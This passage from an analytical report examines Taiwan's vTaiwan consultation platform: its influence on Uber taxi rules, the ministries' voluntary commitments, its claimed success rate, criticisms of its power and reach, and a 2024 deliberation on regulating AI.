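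Participants also used the discussion to check facts. Uber had advertised NT$20 million of extra insurance cover, and one participant asked repeatedly which company provided it. Uber's representatives could not show the policy. They said nobody had yet made a claim, and later agreed to give the policy to Jaclyn Tsai's office.

Shareable reports that Uber made firmer commitments at the meeting, agreeing to encourage drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. The transcript records no agreement to register. The Control Yuan found that Uber made a similar commitment three months later, on 24 November, when its regional head visited the cabinet and promised to arrange passenger insurance, pay tax, and either apply to run a taxi service or work with legal transport firms. Shareable may have merged the two occasions.

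The August meeting produced no draft rule. Tang called it part of "stage zero", with at least 30 more days of online discussion and working-group meetings to come.

### The regulation, and Uber's exit and return

On 23 May 2016, according to Shareable, the government agreed to ratify the survey's points of consensus, with looser taxi rules to start that July. The Control Yuan gives later dates, reporting that the ministry completed the rules for "multi-purpose taxis" on 25 October 2016 and that the scheme began operating on 21 March 2017.

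Taxi drivers protested outside parliament and the cabinet in July and August 2016. Members of parliament proposed an amendment to the Highway Act that raised the maximum fine for unlicensed transport to NT$25 million. The amendment took effect on 6 January 2017. Over the next five weeks, the authorities fined Uber 43 times, for a total of NT$1.031 billion, and on 10 February Uber suspended its private-car service. It returned on 13 April, working with car rental firms that supplied drivers. The Control Yuan reported suspicions that some of these arrangements were taxi services in disguise.

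Uber had also begun working with taxis. Taipei Times' *Uber Taiwan to launch service using taxis* describes a January 2017 partnership with a drivers' union, at standard taxi fares. Uber still intended to keep UberX. In April 2019, Uber still resisted switching to the multi-purpose system. In SayIt's *Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019), Uber's Jain objects to limits on licences and a lack of flexible pricing. Tang replies that the rules do have a surge-pricing clause, which came from the 2015 consultation. Tang later described Uber as a registered taxi fleet that never charged less than the meter, and in another conversation mentioned existing fleets that took bookings through Uber's app.

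### How much of the rule came from the consultation?

The Control Yuan's report does not mention vTaiwan, so linking the rules to the survey means comparing their contents and dates.

| Provision | Link to the consultation | Other likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Driver details, route tracking, fare estimates, ratings and electronic payment | The statement on matching Uber's quality of service | The ministry modelled the scheme on Uber |
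| Operators set fares within a range that local government approves | Tang credits the consultation; Taiwan Taxi asked for flexible fares at the meeting | The taxi industry's own commercial interest |
| Cars need not be yellow but cannot pick people up on the street | A list of "ratified consensus" on archive.tw | The ministry was already discussing "high-grade taxis" in August 2015 |
| Passenger insurance | The statement with 92% support | Taxis already had to carry it |
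| Payment of tax | One of the joint recommendations | The ministry's condition of January 2015 |
| Fines of up to NT$25 million | None; participants rejected suspending Uber without discussion | The amendment from members of parliament |

The consultation most plausibly influenced the service requirements and flexible fares, but the ministry wrote the rules itself and could have copied Uber's features without a survey. Insurance and tax requirements had wide support, but the government had already imposed both. The higher fines that stopped UberX came from parliament.

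The biggest difference concerns private cars. The first point on the archive.tw list is that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal, but the multi-purpose rules did not legalise them. The rules allowed taxis to look and work more like Uber's cars, which is much closer to what the ministry had offered at the August meeting than to the new category Uber wanted.

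## Did ministries have to act on the results, and did they?

No law ever required a ministry to adopt what vTaiwan's participants agreed on. The transport ministry, for example, was free to leave private cars out of its new taxi rules, whatever the UberX survey had found. Ministries promised only to take part, to answer questions and, often, to give reasons when they turned something down. Many accounts do not distinguish these promises from the later duty to appoint participation officers, which makes the process sound more binding than it was.

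### What the ministries had promised

Jaclyn Tsai made the first commitment in 2014. That July she requested cases, in what g0v called an invitation. She headed no ministry, so her assurance that ministries would reply depended only on her standing in the cabinet. Tang inherited this role. In the 2020 interview with Noveck and Gambrell on archive.tw, Tang spoke of "the binding power that I'm currently holding" and hoped to turn it into a legal requirement, which implies that it was not yet one.

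The seven-day limit for forum replies was also voluntary. PNN, a news site of Taiwan's public broadcaster, describes agencies as willing to give an initial response within seven days so that stakeholders could continue the discussion. A ministry could reply in time without changing its draft.

The point-by-point explanation that Noveck and colleagues describe was common practice on vTaiwan but not a requirement. Join, the government's own platform, has a firmer rule. According to MIT Technology Review, an agency that agrees to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects any petition with more than 5,000 signatures.

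Only the duty to appoint participation officers is set out in an official text, the directions that the Executive Yuan (2017) issued on 4 December 2017. Every ministry must designate at least one officer "of appropriate rank and full authorization", who works under a deputy head or chief information officer. When an issue involves complex stakeholder relationships or intense public participation, the officer helps the agency's head assess whether to use an open process. The agency must give "full consideration" to transparency, participation and similar principles, but it does not have to hold a consultation or adopt the result.

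The directions do not mention vTaiwan, so Noveck and colleagues go beyond the text when they describe the officers as responsible for engaging in the vTaiwan process. Later rules, in PDIS's *Open Government Participation Officer Network Reformation* (2020), required each ministry to suggest at least one topic a year for the network's collaborative meetings, which were also the government's own.

| Commitment | Who made it | Form | What it required |
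|---|---|---|---|
| Take part and respond (2014) | Jaclyn Tsai | Invitation to ministries, backed by her own undertaking | Nothing enforceable |
| Reply on the forum within seven days | Participating ministries | Voluntary forum rule | A first reply |
| Explain a refusal point by point | Participating ministries | Practice on vTaiwan, rule on Join | Reasons |
| Appoint participation officers (2017) | The cabinet | Written directions to ministries | An appointment, and an assessment of whether to consult |

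### The digital communications bill

Supporters tried to give the process a legal basis. According to g0v's inventory, a package of "Digital Convergence Laws" went up for consultation on vTaiwan in March 2016, and a revised draft of one of them that December included a "vTaiwan-like multi-stakeholder mechanism". That draft was probably an early version of the digital communications bill, which Tang called "a vTaiwan product".

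Tang's descriptions of the bill vary in how much it would have required of the government. Tang told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the government would have a "duty to support" open deliberation on digital-economy issues, but nobody had settled what "support" meant. In an undated conversation, Tang said the bill would allow constant state support for such processes "without over fixating on vTaiwan". In the 2020 interview, Tang said the cabinet would have to respond to citizen-led forums on issues that cut across ministries, which would still have left it free to say no.

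Parliament did not pass the bill, for what Tang called "a very technical reason": the bill made the whole cabinet responsible, but both main presidential candidates had since promised a dedicated digital ministry or council. Tang expected the law creating that body to include the clause, with support from four parties. This is an advocate's account, and it does not explain why parliament did not amend the wording instead.

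The digital ministry opened in August 2022 with Tang as its first minister, but it apparently did not settle whether the central government should make deliberation like vTaiwan's an official part of policymaking. vTaiwan's volunteers were still debating that question in November 2024.

### How often did the government act?

vTaiwan's best-known statistic is that about 80% of its cases led to "decisive government action". The figure comes from the volunteers, and later writers changed what it counts.

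| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | g0v's inventory | 16 of 19 topics (84%) contributed to decisive government action |
| February 2018 | g0v's information page | 80% of 26 cases led to "some decisive government action" |
| October 2020 | Noveck and colleagues | 26 pieces of national legislation; more than 80% of processes led to decisive action |
| December 2023 | vTaiwan | 80% of "more than 28 cases" led to some decisive action |
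| February 2025 | *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* | vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation |

None of these sources defines "decisive government action". It evidently covers more than laws, since vTaiwan's results include a crowdfunding regulation and an open data licence. In the cyberbullying case, Tang recalled, participants decided that Taiwan did not need a law. A generous count could include that decision, as well as a bill that reached parliament and failed there. The wording also became stronger between 2017 and 2018, from topics that "contributed" to government action to cases that "led to" it. The difference matters for cases such as the taxi rules that followed the UberX survey.

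The percentages are plausible but rough. Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases, so roughly five of the seven added after January 2017 would have succeeded. By 2023 the number of cases had grown but the percentage had not changed, which suggests the volunteers carried over a rounded figure. The count also leaves out issues that ministries declined to take on.

By January 2020, the 26 cases were being described as 26 laws. Gambrell, who worked with Noveck at the GovLab, a research group at New York University, told Tang that they regularly cited "26 pieces of legislation" and asked whether the number had changed. Tang replied that a few had moved from draft to law but that the number was the same, and did not point out that the 26 were cases. The reply implies that some of them had been drafts until recently. That October, Noveck and colleagues published both figures in the same briefing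 note. The figures are hard to reconcile, because if a fifth of the 26 cases produced no decisive action, some of the others must have produced more than one law each to reach 26.

### Online alcohol sales and the FinTech sandbox

The finance ministry decided around 2011 to legalise online alcohol sales, but its talks with merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried about children's access to alcohol produced no agreement. MIT Technology Review reports that about 450 people began discussing the question on vTaiwan in March 2016. Within weeks they recommended allowing only a few platforms and distributors to sell alcohol online, and requiring customers to pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Pol.is, said the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" once the two sides could see each other's ideas.

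By late April the government had put the recommendations into a bill, which g0v's inventory credits to the finance ministry's tax agency, and sent it to parliament. A month later Tsai Ing-wen's government took office and withdrew every bill awaiting approval. Observers thought the new president wanted to set her agenda apart from her predecessor's. The withdrawal was therefore not a judgment on the consultation, but the new government did not revive the bill, which was still not law in August 2018.

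None of the ministries' commitments covered this situation. The finance ministry had taken part, responded and even adopted the recommendations. Noveck and colleagues state that Taiwan's legislature will consider any issue that goes through vTaiwan, but here the cabinet could withdraw the bill before the legislature decided anything.

The FinTech sandbox proposal became law even though it skipped the reflection stage. vTaiwan lists it among its accomplishments and claims to have "helped pass" the act. The modest wording is appropriate because, without a consultation meeting, it is harder to connect the law to anything participants agreed on. The alcohol proposal was clearly connected to what participants agreed on, but it did not become law.

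In both cases, how much the government wanted a law mattered more than how fully the issue had gone through the four stages, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. Tang thinks the sandbox had a longer-term effect, as similar schemes followed for self-driving vehicles, 5G and the platform economy.

### Criticism of vTaiwan's power

Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore it. Chia-Liang Kao, the g0v co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that "the end goal is legislation". He warned that if recommendations kept ending up like the alcohol bill, people might come to see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

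Tang disagrees with Kao about the goal of the process, which Tang has described as designed to end well before legislation. The alcohol consultation failed by Kao's standard, but by Tang's it had succeeded before the bill reached parliament.

Noveck defended vTaiwan, saying that most participatory projects are not binding on governments and that Taiwan's was "far more institutionalized" than others. Politicians closer to the project were less encouraging. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the government and had at times come "close to death".

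In an August 2025 interview on archive.tw, Tang said that civil servants resist reforms that save time but increase the risk to their minister, or that reduce risk but add a lot of work. A duty to adopt whatever a consultation produced would be a considerable risk, so it might have made ministries less willing to join. This is a reasonable argument for a voluntary process, but such a process has no protection when ministers lose interest. In *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study that the digital ministry published, Liu and Chiang (2024) found that partnerships between governments and civic technology groups are vulnerable to shifts in political will.

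Tang also suggested that such methods work best when an issue is urgent or nobody knows which agency is responsible for it. In 2014, when President Ma's approval rating was 9%, almost any process with more public support met little resistance. A popular government has less reason to share control of its agenda, which may help explain why vTaiwan later lost influence.

### Criticism of its reach

vTaiwan's participants chose themselves, and most were comfortable online. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* concludes that the demanding process favours educated, tech-savvy people. Chen, in *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*, adds a reason to be careful with vTaiwan's consensus. Its participants were mostly familiar with the internet and thought well of the minister in charge, and Chen links this to how easily they agreed. A more varied group might have found agreement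 harder.

One answer is to limit vTaiwan to digital topics, where the people affected are likely to be online. PNN makes this point about Uber and Airbnb. The argument works better for passengers than for taxi drivers, who had a large stake in the Uber case whether or not they used the internet much. The limit also keeps vTaiwan away from the issues that matter to most people. Kao thought the government should have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, and that this would have built its credibility.

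Tang responded mainly by moving the methods into government. Tang described Join's process as basically the same as vTaiwan's, with career officials in place of volunteers. According to the 2025 interview, participation officers took up two cases a month, one they chose by vote from citizens' petitions and one from ministers. They did this for three years before the pandemic, when they turned more to communication than deliberation.

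These cases covered a much wider range of subjects, such as a hospital in the far south and a fishing ban in a marine park. In one case, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers, sex offenders and child abusers. The voters started in three camps, one of which thought caning was too lenient, but eventually agreed on ways to prevent the crimes. By August 2018 the government was considering alcohol locks for cars.

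Join also reached far more people than vTaiwan, nearly five million by 2018 compared with 200,000. But most of its users only sign petitions, and Bertelsmann Stiftung found little in-depth interaction there. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 proposals, about 2%, had reached the threshold for a response. Join addresses the complaint about digital topics fairly well. It addresses Hsu's less well, since an agency can still refuse a proposal as long as it explains why.

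### vTaiwan without the government

In 2023, vTaiwan worked with Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, and the AI Objectives Institute on a project for OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. The participants discussed principles for AI using Pol.is and, in some early experiments, language models. The results were meant for a company, so no ministry had to respond.

In their record of a meeting on 12 November 2024, vTaiwan's volunteers write of keeping the community going after the government's role had ended (vTaiwan, 2024). The meeting was about whether the central government should make online deliberation official. Beforehand, 56 people cast 1,080 votes on Polis, which sorted 41 of them into groups of 6 and 35. The smaller group worried that deliberation would lose its freedom if it became official, while the larger one thought official status would be good for open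 government. Both groups agreed that the government should publish the results of deliberation and follow up on them.

More than twenty people came to the meeting. They considered penalizing agencies that failed to consult, which seemed possible in theory but very contentious in practice. One participant pointed out that an agency could follow every step of a procedure and still ignore the outcome. Another idea was to require ministers to attend and respond to the results in person, similar to what Tsai had arranged informally ten years earlier.

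### The AI round of December 2024

The volunteers held their next consultation, on how Taiwan should regulate AI, with the Taiwan Network Information Center (TWNIC), which manages the country's internet domain names. According to g0v's planning notes, *vtaiwan 與TWNIC 合作*, the consultation began as part of a doctoral student's research on how deliberation affects trust in government. The plan was to run three to five sessions, recruit a random sample from March 2025, and publish the findings in a TWNIC white paper on internet policy. It is unclear whether the later sessions took place.

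By 17 December, 104 people had voted on Polis, which divided them into five groups, the most the software allows. Three days later, 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei. Consultation meetings had usually started from points of agreement, but here the organisers picked five statements that had divided the online voters. Participants rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard people with different views explain themselves, and rated it again.

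*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* reports these changes:

- On whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69, the clearest shift towards agreement.
- On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of participants changed their answer, and the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34.
- On whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, only 30% changed their answer.

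The paper concludes that deliberation reduced polarisation and built consensus, but its numbers support this only in part. The standard deviation of answers fell by a quarter on disclosure but by only 5% on the market. On stereotypes, the paper's consensus index, which is 1 / (1 + standard deviation), rose from 0.41 to 0.43, so the standard deviation fell from about 1.44 to 1.33, or roughly 8%. The group as a whole moved towards agreement, but members' answers on the market and stereotypes still differed almost as much as before.

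The numbers are also small. With at most 44 people in the room, 53.1% can only be 17 out of 32. No comparison group voted twice without a discussion, so some of the change may come from repetition or from seeing other people's answers on the screen, as the paper acknowledges. Participants were self-selected, the organisers collected no demographic data, and some people objected to the wording of the statements. Joshua Yang, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped design the method and contributed to vTaiwan's record of the November meeting.

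The consultation came late in the drafting of Taiwan's AI law. The National Science and Technology Council announced a draft on 15 July 2024, five months before the workshop. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) describes the bill that the cabinet approved in August 2025 as a slightly revised version of that draft. Parliament passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*.

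The official announcement, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, mentions consultation with industry, government and academia, expert meetings, and public hearings from April 2025. It does not mention vTaiwan. The act's principles include transparency, fairness and accountability, which the workshop also discussed. But if the bill changed so little after July 2024, those principles were probably in it before anyone voted.
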